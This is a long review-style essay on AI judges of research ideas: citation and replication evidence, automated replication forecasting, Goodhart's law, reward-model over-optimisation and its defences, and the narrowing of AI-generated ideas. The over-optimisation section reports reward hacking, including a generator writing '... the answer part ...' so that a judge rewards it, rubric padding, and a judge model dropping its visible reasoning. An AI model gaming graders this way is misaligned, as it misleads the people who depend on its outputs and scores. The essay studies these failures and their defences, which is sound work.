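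Suppose a laboratory has 200 ideas, of which 40 are sound, and Claude Opus 4.6 screens them with the strict instructions from SoundnessBench. At the error rates above, it would reject about 116 of the 160 unsound ideas and 13 of the sound ones. Of the 71 that remain, 27 would be sound. This saves experts a lot of reading but loses a third of the sound ideas, which may be acceptable if ideas are plentiful and the best ones aren't more likely to be rejected. GPT-5.4 with the same instructions would reject all 200.

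A model's confidence could help decide which cases need a human judge. When Gong and colleagues kept only the 10% of predictions their trained models were most confident about, accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. But GPT-5.5 was badly overconfident, so this approach probably requires a model trained on the relevant field.

Xin and colleagues also tried using IdeaReward to choose the best of seven AI-generated ideas on each of 60 topics. Two AI researchers compared its choices with those of three other judges:

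| IdeaReward compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B, a general-purpose reward model | 31 | 7 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22 | 10 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 11 | 30 |

InternLM2 was close to guessing on the review and citation pairs, so the first result suggests that IdeaReward's choices are better than near-random ones. Its lead over GLM-5.2 has borderline statistical significance, and its lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. The two researchers also judged only the proposals, since nobody carried out the ideas.

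## Do citations and approval track truth?

Suppose a medical team proposes to test whether a cheap vitamin prevents migraines. The answer is already settled before anyone runs a trial, although nobody knows it. The idea is also important, since millions of people would benefit if the vitamin worked. But it has no citations yet, and the eventual paper's citation count will depend on the result, the quality of the trial, and what other researchers happen to be working on. A trial that found no benefit might get few citations even though it was worth doing.

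An idea can be true or important before anyone tests it, but other researchers can't use its results until someone does. A paper can also be widely used without containing an important truth. For example, a paper that introduces statistical software may collect thousands of citations without making any claim that could turn out to be false. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that researchers choose what to cite mainly to persuade readers. Even Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, thought citations reflect a source's utility, not its quality.

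Researchers can roughly check whether citations go to true claims through *replication*, which means repeating a study with new data. A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues report that 49% of 164 papers passed this test. With other reasonable definitions of success, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

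### Citations of findings that failed to replicate

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared the citations of 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*, and half of them failed to replicate. By the end of 2019, those papers had on average 153 more citations than the ones that replicated, or about 16 more per year. For comparison, papers in the psychology journals averaged 3 to 6 citations a year, and papers in *Nature* and *Science* about 40. Only 12% of the later papers that cited a failed finding acknowledged that it had failed to replicate.

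The evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Citation counts are very uneven, so a few famous papers can greatly affect an average of 40. In the psychology project alone, the gap was small and not statistically significant. The replications also usually tested only one result per paper.

A failed replication doesn't prove that a claim is false, either. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates the chance that a finding in experimental economics reflects an effect close to zero when it only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.05). That chance is 16% before any replication. A successful replication with the same sample size lowers it to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because small studies often miss real effects. For the social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the chance starts at 76% and rises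 to 82% after a failure. The replication projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used generally had larger samples than the original studies, so their failures are stronger evidence against a claim than these figures imply.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results. This could produce a gap in reliability between interesting and dull published papers even if there was none among the papers submitted. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, 25 in each combination of interesting or dull and solid or shaky, and rejects only the dull, shaky ones. It then publishes 25 dull papers, all of them solid, and 50 interesting ones, only half of them solid. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy couldn't test this explanation because they had no data on rejected papers. If it is right, the gap may not apply to research ideas, which haven't been through this filter. Popular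 and unpopular ideas would then be equally likely to be true.

Larger studies also find little or no relationship between citations and indicators of research quality. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, used 190 replication attempts and 45,144 articles from psychology and neuroscience. Citations weakly and inconsistently predicted whether findings replicated, how strong the statistical evidence was, and whether the articles reported their statistics correctly. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, also found that citations don't predict replicability in psychology.

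There is some evidence of a positive link in systems biology, where researchers build computer models of living cells. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that, among papers from 2013 to 2020, those with reproducible models got about 30% more citations. Reproducing a model means getting its published results again, which is a weaker test than replication with new data. The link probably exists because other researchers can build on a model only if it runs. Citations may therefore track truth better in fields where using a result also tests it. A machine learning researcher who adopts a method soon finds out if it doesn't work, while a psychologist can mention a finding without relying on it. So the results from psychology may not apply to the physics and computer science papers that Tong and colleagues used to train their judge.

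### How far citations correct themselves

Supporters of citations could reply that mistaken findings eventually lose favour. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. After the failure, the papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% below the 24.1 predicted from their earlier trend, and the decline grew over time. Other criticism of the papers may have contributed to it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no such decline, but they had at most four years of data after each replication.

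A fall of this size barely changes a paper's total citations. Suppose a paper would normally collect 24 citations a year for 15 years, but fails to replicate after ten years. A 14% drop over the last five years reduces the total from 360 to about 343, or 5%. Tong and colleagues used only pairs of papers whose citation counts differed by at least 30%, so such a drop would rarely change which paper their judge was trained to rank higher.

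Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, is a much clearer warning. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that retracted papers get significantly fewer citations afterwards. But earlier citations still count, and a failed replication doesn't normally lead to a retraction.

Many findings also never undergo a test that could correct them. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found a suitable replication for only 24.

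### Slow recognition of novel work

Citations can also undervalue good work, at least for a while. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, such as one on insect behaviour and one on traffic engineering. It gave more weight to combinations that are harder to make.

Wang and colleagues applied this measure to 1,056,936 articles from 2001 across all disciplines. The novel papers took longer to gain recognition and were less likely to be among the most cited over short periods. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors (average citations per paper) than expected. The measure is crude because it misses new ideas that draw on a familiar set of journals, and an odd combination of journals doesn't guarantee an original idea. But with so many articles,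 the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

How much this matters depends on how many neglected papers gain recognition later. According to Lewandowsky and Oberauer, very few psychology papers become highly cited after the first few years. Long-delayed recognition therefore seems rare, but major discoveries are also rare, and a method for finding valuable ideas shouldn't miss them.

The delay is a particular problem for tests on recent papers, such as Tong and colleagues' test on papers from 2025. Suppose paper A collects 40 citations in its first two years and 5 a year after that, while paper B collects 10 in its first two years and then 20 a year. The papers are level after four years, and after ten years B leads by 170 to 80. A judge trained on two-year counts would learn to rate A higher.

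### What matching by field and year can correct

Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. To see what this achieves, one can treat a paper's citations as the result of several influences that add up on a logarithmic scale:

log(citations) = field + age + topic + fame + usefulness + ease of follow-up + merit + luck

Here merit means the truth and importance of the paper's claims. Comparing two papers of the same field and age cancels the field and age terms, but all the others remain.

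Famous authors still have an advantage, and so do fashionable topics, since a subfield as broad as NLP includes both chatbots and speech recognition for languages with few speakers. Dougherty and Horne list further influences, including the size of an author's social network and the length of the title. Tong and colleagues also tested pairs from the same professor and pairs on the same topic, which remove much of the effect of fame or fashion.

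Usefulness and ease of follow-up are harder to remove because they belong to the individual paper. Many groups can write a paper using a new dataset, but few can follow up a result that needs a particle accelerator. Matching papers more closely by topic can also remove something valuable, because part of scientific taste is choosing a good topic before it becomes popular. A judge that only compares papers on the same topic can't learn to do this.

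Citations don't track truth even when similar papers are compared. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared papers within each replication project, which accounts for most differences between fields, and in some analyses they also adjusted for the number and seniority of the authors. The papers that failed to replicate still had more citations than those that replicated.

### Agreement with expert judgement

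A correlation between citation counts and expert ratings would be some evidence that both reflect quality. Dougherty and Horne describe the links found in earlier studies as weak or inconsistent. Rasool and colleagues found a stronger link than that description suggests, with a correlation of 0.49 between reviewers' ratings of rejected machine learning papers and the papers' later citations.

Some of the weakness comes from noise in the experts' judgements. Dougherty and Horne cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which two panels reviewed the same papers. An estimated 60% of decisions were arbitrary, compared with 78% if the panels had decided at random. In an older experiment, researchers resubmitted 12 published psychology articles under different authors' names, and most of those that got a new review were rejected, often for serious flaws in method. Even if reviewers'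 judgements closely matched citations, that wouldn't show that either tracks truth, because reviewers and citing researchers might both favour exciting results.

### Asking researchers whether a finding will hold

Researchers seem to know something about which findings are true when asked directly. In a replication *prediction market*, they trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents means the traders collectively give the finding a 70% chance of replicating.

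Researchers had traded in prediction markets on all 80 of the findings that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied, and the prices predicted which ones would replicate. Yet the papers that traders doubted had more citations. Researchers as a group had some idea of which findings were unreliable, but their citations didn't reflect it. The traders and the researchers who cited the papers weren't necessarily the same people, and a researcher can also doubt a finding but still cite it because it raised an interesting question.

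However, much of this knowledge may come from reading the statistics. Vu and Faridani built a formula that predicts replication from the original test statistics alone, and compared it with prediction markets on 70 studies. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The formula scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220, so neither did much better than that. The markets did better than the formula on studies from *Nature* and *Science* (0.190 against 0.217) and worse on economics studies (0.226 against 0.188).

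This limits what we can learn from the markets about research ideas, because an untested idea has no statistics to examine. Forecasters would have to judge its plausibility, and experts may be much worse at that. In the study by Wen, Si and colleagues, experts predicting which of two AI methods would perform better did no better than chance.

### Automated forecasts of replication

A large US research programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) tested how well people and machines could predict replicability. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts from two projects for 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and trading, and repliCATS used structured group discussion.

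The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, then ran a competition for automated forecasts. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* covers its first two rounds, which used claims from the same programme. Pairwise accuracy is measured on pairs of claims in which one replicated and the other didn't.

| Forecaster | Claims tested | Pairwise accuracy | Right about a single claim |
|---|---|---|---|
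| Replication Markets | 37 | 76% | 73% |
| repliCATS | 37 | 76% | 68% |
| Automated methods, round 1 (median) | 132 | 53% | 51% |
| Automated methods, round 2 (median) | 130 | 66% | 63% |

The human figures come from only 37 claims, so their margin of error is roughly 15 points, and the best automated methods may already be as good as people. The third round, which used 41 claims about health behaviour, was less encouraging. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 teams beat a Brier score of 0.25, even though each team was judged by its best set of predictions. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since 61% of the claims that the teams' models rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth.

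The data a model learns from may matter a great deal. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three AI systems to predict experts' assessments of replicability. The systems matched the general spread of those assessments fairly well, but couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Learning to imitate the experts' opinions therefore didn't give these systems the experts' ability to recognise true claims. In the competition, by contrast, teams trained their models on replication outcomes, and their forecasts improved in the second round, when they also had the outcomes from the first.

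Combining people and machines may improve estimates of whether studies will replicate. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), people and trained software agents traded in the same markets on 30 studies. The mixed markets did at least as well as agent-only markets in four of six fields, but this is weak evidence because each field had only five studies.

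Most of these methods need a finished paper. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* reports that the text of a paper improves predictions of whether its findings will replicate, even after accounting for facts such as who wrote it. Authors may write differently when their results are shaky. A proposal can't contain this clue, because its author hasn't seen any results.

Simulating the experiment could be a way to evaluate proposals. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had language models answer as the participants in 14 studies, then checked whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. The best model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 77%. But nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so always predicting replication would score 78% if replications are the cases to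 find. This kind of simulation also only suits studies of human behaviour.

A better judge of ideas might therefore predict separately whether an idea will hold up and whether other researchers will use it. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate the probability that each hypothesis was true, but nobody has tested the hypotheses to see whether those ratings were right. Training a model on the results of such tests is also difficult because there are so few. Chakravorti and colleagues had 402 replications to train their agents on, all in the social and behavioural sciences, while Tong and colleagues had 720,341 pairs of papers labelled by citations.

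## What happens when a predicted score becomes the target

A judge that ranks published papers fairly well is still vulnerable to over-optimisation, since the researchers who wrote those papers weren't trying to raise its scores. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower point that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone uses them for control.

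Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, which often occur together. The examples here apply them to research ideas:

- *Regressional*: every inexact score includes some error, so the top-scoring ideas tend to have lucky errors as well as real merit. If three reviewers rate each of 200 proposals, the winner is probably a good proposal that also got generous reviewers.
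- *Extremal*: the score tracks quality in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Among human proposals, those with more detailed experiment plans may well be better. A generator that takes this further could produce a plan with sixty experiments that no laboratory would ever finish.
- *Causal*: someone raises the score in a way that has no effect on quality. Researchers often give a catchy name to a method that works, so catchy names may go with citations. Naming an untested method could raise its predicted citations, but it won't make the method work.
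- *Adversarial*: someone with different goals exploits the score. If a funder screens proposals with a publicly available judge, applicants can rewrite theirs until the judge approves.

### Selecting from a fixed pool

Suppose each idea has a level of truth, meaning how well its claims would hold up, and a level of popularity. Both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of each other. The judge's score depends mostly on popularity:

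score = 0.3 × truth + 0.954 × popularity

These weights give the score a standard deviation of 1 as well, and a correlation of 0.3 with truth.

A laboratory generates 100 ideas and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen idea's expected popularity is 0.954 × 2.51 = 2.39, and its expected truth is 0.3 × 2.51 = 0.75.

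Selection still helps, since the winner's true value is above average about 78% of the time. But the laboratory gets less than a third of the predicted improvement. A larger pool doesn't help much, as even the top-scoring idea out of 10,000 has an expected true value of only 1.16.

This result depends on truth and popularity being independent. If exciting ideas were less likely to be true, with a correlation of −0.31, selection would not make the chosen ideas any more likely to be true, and with a stronger negative correlation it would make them less likely to be true.

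The shape of the distribution also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often the measure is extremely wrong. Frequent extreme errors make Goodhart's law more of a problem, and optimising too hard can be useless for the true goal or even harm it. Citation counts are very uneven, so popularity may well have such extremes. The highest-scoring idea would then usually be exceptionally popular but only about average in truth.

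### Training a generator

Best-of-N selection leaves the generator as it was, while training changes what it writes. Suppose the generator has a fixed amount of effort to divide between truth and popularity, so that

truth² + popularity² = 1

An equal split between truth and popularity gives 0.71 of each and a score of 0.89. The highest score, 1.00, requires a popularity of 0.954 and a truth of only 0.30. Moving from the equal split to the highest-scoring one raises the score by 13% and cuts truth by more than half.

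The difference comes from assuming a trade-off between popularity and truth. In the pool of 100 ideas, a very popular idea was just as likely to be true as any other, but here more popularity means less truth. This trade-off is plausible for a generator that is already doing about as well as it can within a fixed format. An abstract has limited space, so a sentence about broad applications may replace one about a control experiment. The trade-off is less plausible early in training, when a weak generator can improve in both respects.

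One can combine the two situations by treating the effort limit as a maximum. Suppose a generator starts with 0.20 of each quality, and training always moves it in the direction that raises the score fastest:

| Stage | Truth | Popularity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| When it reaches the limit | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| At the highest score | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

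Truth doubles and then falls by more than a quarter, while the score keeps rising throughout. Stopping when truth peaks would leave the score almost as high, but someone watching only the score would see nothing wrong and couldn't tell when to stop.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in language models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large reward model, which they called the gold model, stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. As the smaller models' scores went up, the gold score rose at first and later fell. These formulas fit the results:

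gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection

gold score = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation does damage. For best-of-N selection, d² = log N − (N − 1)/N. If α were four times β, the gold score would peak at d = 2, or about 150 candidates, and choosing from a larger pool would give worse answers.

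In the bell-curve example, by contrast, a larger pool always meant a higher true value on average. Gao and colleagues point out that random error of that kind can't explain a falling gold score. They mainly blame the extremal form of Goodhart's law: heavy optimisation produces answers unlike those the smaller reward model learned from. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

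In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) observed over-optimisation in research plans. They used a language model to extract a research goal and a rubric, a list of criteria that a good plan should meet, from each of several thousand published papers. They then trained another model to write plans for these goals, with a frozen copy of that model as the grader. The copy's grades kept rising, but after about 120 training steps, grades from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer kept pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Claude also rated the plans as increasingly inefficient in cost and effort, while the copy rated them as increasingly efficient.

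The team therefore kept the version from step 100. Machine learning experts compared its plans with the untrained model's on 100 goals and preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time overall, but only 36% of the time on feasibility alone. Moderate optimisation seems to have improved the plans overall but made them more complicated. The experts didn't see plans from later in training, so we don't know whether their judgments would have shown the same decline as Claude's.

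During training, a generator can also learn to exploit loopholes in how its judge works. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) rewarded a generator when an LLM judge decided that its idea matched the method of a real paper on the same question. Some of the ideas became far too long or too vague. In one case, the generator wrote "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. The judge, which had been given the paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea itself and rewarded the generator for the match.

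*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. This helps to explain why training a generator on a judge's scores can do more damage than using them to select ideas. Random noise can make a mediocre idea win once, but the generator can't learn to exploit it. Training can reinforce ways of exploiting a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers. For example, *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that a creative writing model trained against an ordinary reward model added more than three times as much needless explanation and self-praise as one trained only on examples.

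A stronger judge reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong model judging the answers against a rubric. Three leading models then reviewed the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

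Even with the strong checker, the answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. When the three reviewing models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric for research ideas could easily have the same fault, because it is easier to check that a plan mentions a control group than to check that the control group makes sense.

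Models trained to judge research ideas can also take shortcuts during training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learning to pick the better of two ideas eventually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only the answer. It earned about as much reward as before, so its choices probably didn't get worse, but users could no longer read its reasons.

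### Better text, same science

A system can also raise a score by rewriting the text. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that revises finished papers to increase their predicted citations. It first searches for review criteria that predict citations. One language model proposes a list of criteria, and another scores papers on each one. A statistical model then uses the scores to predict how many influential citations each paper will have after a year, meaning citations from later papers that make significant use of it. The system keeps the list that predicts best, changes it and tries again.

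On machine learning papers, predictions based on the best criteria were off by just under 2 citations on average, while predictions based on human reviewers' scores were off by about 5. But papers in the dataset had only 2.07 influential citations on average, so always predicting zero would be off by just 2.07 across the whole dataset. Unless the test papers had unusually many citations, the criteria may be much less informative than they appear when compared with reviewers' scores.

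In the second stage, the system repeatedly revises a paper's text to raise its score on these criteria, without changing the tables of results. Using OpenAI's o3, it raised the average score by 3.33 points for borderline papers and 2.98 points for papers that reviewers had clearly rejected. People trained in machine learning compared 364 revised papers with the originals without knowing which was which. A majority of raters preferred the revised version in 79% of cases.

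This preference is good evidence that the papers became better written. Clearer writing is valuable because other researchers can't use a result they don't understand. But the system ran no new experiments, so each paper's claims were as likely to be true as before.

The effect on rankings depends on who uses such a system. If every author did, differences in writing would shrink, and the score might become a better guide to the science. If only some did, a polished weak paper could outrank a stronger unpolished one. If clear writing is now a sign of careful work, it would stop being one. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether revised papers actually get more citations, and they warn that authors and AI systems will probably game any measure that becomes a target. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a case in which a judge's scores kept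 rising over many rounds of revision while the quality of the text fell.

Research ideas are more vulnerable to this problem than finished papers, because they have no results to contradict a rewriter's bolder hypothesis or larger promised benefits.

### Metrics as targets in human science

Researchers have faced this kind of pressure for decades because universities and funders use publication and citation counts to decide whom to hire and support. Manheim and Garrabrant quote the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that heavy use of a numerical indicator tends to corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors. Some of the corruption is deliberate. Authors can cite their own papers excessively or agree to cite one another's, and some journal editors have pressed authors to cite their journals.

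Standards can also fall without anyone cheating. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed this with a computer model of competing laboratories in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). In the model, a laboratory that puts less effort into each study can run more studies, but more of its findings are false. New laboratories tend to copy the methods of those that publish most, so over time effort falls and false findings become more common. Replicating studies slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

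Because this is a simulation, it shows what such incentives could do, not how much they have done. In it, new laboratories copy the most productive ones, much as training a generator reinforces its highest-scoring ideas. The process is slower in real science because many researchers care whether their findings are true, colleagues may discover errors when they try to build on a result, and a new generation of laboratories takes years to appear. A generator can go through hundreds of training steps in days, but its developers can also notice a problem, change the reward and start again from an earlier version, which would be much harder with a whole profession.

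### Defences

One defence is to combine several signals, which works if their errors differ. In the selection example, suppose two judges both give truth a weight of 0.3 but respond to unrelated kinds of popularity. Choosing the best of 100 ideas by their average score raises the expected truth from 0.75 to 1.02. If both judges respond to the same kind of popularity, the expected truth stays at 0.75. Exciting results may get both more citations and higher review scores, so a judge trained on both, like the one by Xin and colleagues, could still be easy to exploit.

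Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested multiple signals on research ideas in *TIGER*. They trained five reward models, each on the preferences of a single PhD researcher (two models) or language model (three), and used each to train a small idea generator. Two safeguards limit over-optimisation. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, so persuasive wording doesn't help. A separate quality judge deducts points from ideas that misrepresent or repeat earlier work, would be hard to carry out, would matter little or are incoherent.

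The team also trained versions that each lacked one safeguard, and had one of the language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, compare their ideas with the full system's. Terra preferred the full system's ideas to those of the version without the quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons. Against the version without neutral rewriting, the full system won only 45 of 76, which could be chance. The first result is strong evidence that a second signal improves the ideas, at least by Terra's judgment. But Terra may share the quality judge's preferences, and no human compared these versions. The two PhD researchers compared only the full system with GPT-4.1. One preferred the full system's ideas in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17, which could also be chance.

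Salimi and colleagues made the judge stricter instead. In their final version, two copies of a language model debate whether an idea matches the real paper, and a third decides. On 177 examples that experts had labelled, every match this panel accepted was genuine, compared with 85% for a single judge, but it accepted only 30% of the genuine matches. The examples came from earlier training runs, so the test can't rule out tricks that a new generator might learn. Experts rated the trained generator's ideas above the untrained model's on novelty (3.43 against 2.83 out of 5) and effectiveness, but slightly lower on feasibility. These ratings don't show how much the stricter judge contributed.

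Another approach is to limit optimisation and use a signal held out of training to decide when to stop. Goel and colleagues used Claude's grades of research plans to choose step 100 as the stopping point. The held-out judge has to have different weaknesses from the training judge, and it also becomes a target if developers consult it too often. Li and Jacobson limited best-of-N selection to 32 candidates for a similar reason, but didn't test whether a larger pool would have been worse.

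Developers can also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect as stopping training early. Goel and colleagues tried the penalty on a smaller model, whose plans, as graded by Claude, met 23% of the criteria with the penalty and 30% without it. They left the penalty out of their final method.

Collecting new judgements of the generator's latest output can keep a judge up to date. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new judge, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from four to eight. The calculation relies on simplifying assumptions that they didn't test. None of the studies of idea generators described here updated the judge during training. Doing so would be expensive with expert ratings and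 impossible with citations, because new ideas haven't been cited yet.

An option that requires fewer resources is to keep the judge but vary what it rewards. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of the rubric at each training step so that a model couldn't rely on satisfying the same criteria. They tested this on medical and science answers, using a stronger model as an independent judge. In the science test, the independent judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, but only 16.4 points when about half the criteria were removed at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins, an approach that could be combined with random removal.

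The most direct check is to carry out a random sample of the generated ideas. The sample should include low-scoring ideas and ideas generated before training, because good results from the top-scoring ideas alone wouldn't show that the score had helped. At the execution study's cost of about $2,850 per idea, testing 30 ideas from before training and 30 from after would cost about $171,000. A test of that size would still reliably detect only a fairly large change in quality, about 0.7 standard deviations. None of the studies covered here that trained a generator made this check, though Gu and colleagues acknowledge that judging the scientific impact of their ideas would require carrying them out.

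## Does selecting for expected success narrow research?

If a whole field relied on one judge, the field could end up with a poor set of ideas, even if the judge scored every idea correctly and each choice was sensible on its own.

### Ten groups and three directions

Suppose ten research groups study the same disease, and each has to choose one of three directions:

| Direction | Chance that one group succeeds | Value of a success | Expected value for one group |
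|---|---|---|---|
| Improve an existing drug | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Develop a faster test | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Find a cure | 5% | 60 | 3 |

The groups succeed or fail independently, and a second success in the same direction adds nothing. A judge that ranks directions by expected value would correctly recommend the drug to each group. If all ten follow the advice, the expected total is

10 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 10.0

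The tenth group adds only about 0.01 to this total, but it would have added 3 by working on the cure. The best split is two groups on the drug, two on the test and six on the cure:

10 × (1 − 0.5²) + 10 × (1 − 0.6²) + 60 × (1 − 0.95⁶) ≈ 29.8

Spreading out helps even when most groups don't work on the cure. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a cure is possible, and any group that looks for one will find out whether it is. One group is then enough, and the best total is 21.6, still more than double. A judge that ranked directions only by chance of success would never recommend the cure, however valuable it was.

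Disagreement helps here. Suppose each group relies on its own rough judgement, and has a 50% chance of choosing the drug, 30% the test and 20% the cure. Half the groups then make a choice that looks like a mistake, yet the expected total is 22.4. Disagreement among experts makes single ideas hard to rank, but it also stops everyone from making the same choice. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the opposite situation, in which many people rely on one model and so make similar decisions.

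Research could narrow because models generate similar ideas, because judges reward the same kinds of ideas, or because scientists adopt the same ones.

### What models generate

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas with human papers in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. Each idea started from five related papers. The team combined five language models with five ways of using them, from a single prompt to a version of Co-Scientist, and always asked for novel ideas. These are the average results:

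| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (distance between ideas in the same area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Impact score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The distances come from embeddings, and 0 means identical. The breadth measure uses the starting papers themselves as the human papers, while the other measures use later papers that cited at least one of them.

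The AI ideas had less breadth in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. Some of the gap may be due to style, since a few models writing in a fixed format probably sound more alike than thousands of authors do. Using several models would close less than half of the gap, since ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas included a question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method.

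The impact scores are much weaker evidence. An AI idea has no citations, so its score is the average for the 20 human papers most similar to it, adjusted for area and year, while a human paper's score uses its own citations. When Tang and Yang tried the neighbour method on human papers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.155 with actual citations, so it would pick the more cited of two papers about 55% of the time. Averages over thousands of ideas can still be informative, but a fair comparison would score the human papers by their neighbours too. The overall AI score is also puzzling, because it is lower than the separate scores for all five ways of using the models (0.411 to 0.427). With those scores, the gap would be 0.065 to 0.081, not 0.105.

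GPT-5.4 was the only model to match the human impact score (0.472 against 0.464), and it also had the least breadth. Among the other four models, those with more breadth had higher impact scores, so there was no consistent trade-off between impact and breadth across the five models.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked at the kinds of ideas that models propose. For each of 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier studies that probably inspired it. Nine models then proposed ideas based on the titles and abstracts of those studies. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method:

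| | Human ideas | AI ideas (range across models) |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Evenness across kinds of motivation | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| Evenness across kinds of method | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |

Evenness here is normalised entropy, which is 1 if ideas are spread equally over the seven categories and 0 if they all fall into one. For two models examined more closely, 34.2% of ideas were mainly about integrating things, compared with 2.4% of human ideas. Human authors were about ten times as likely to propose replacing a specific part of an existing method.

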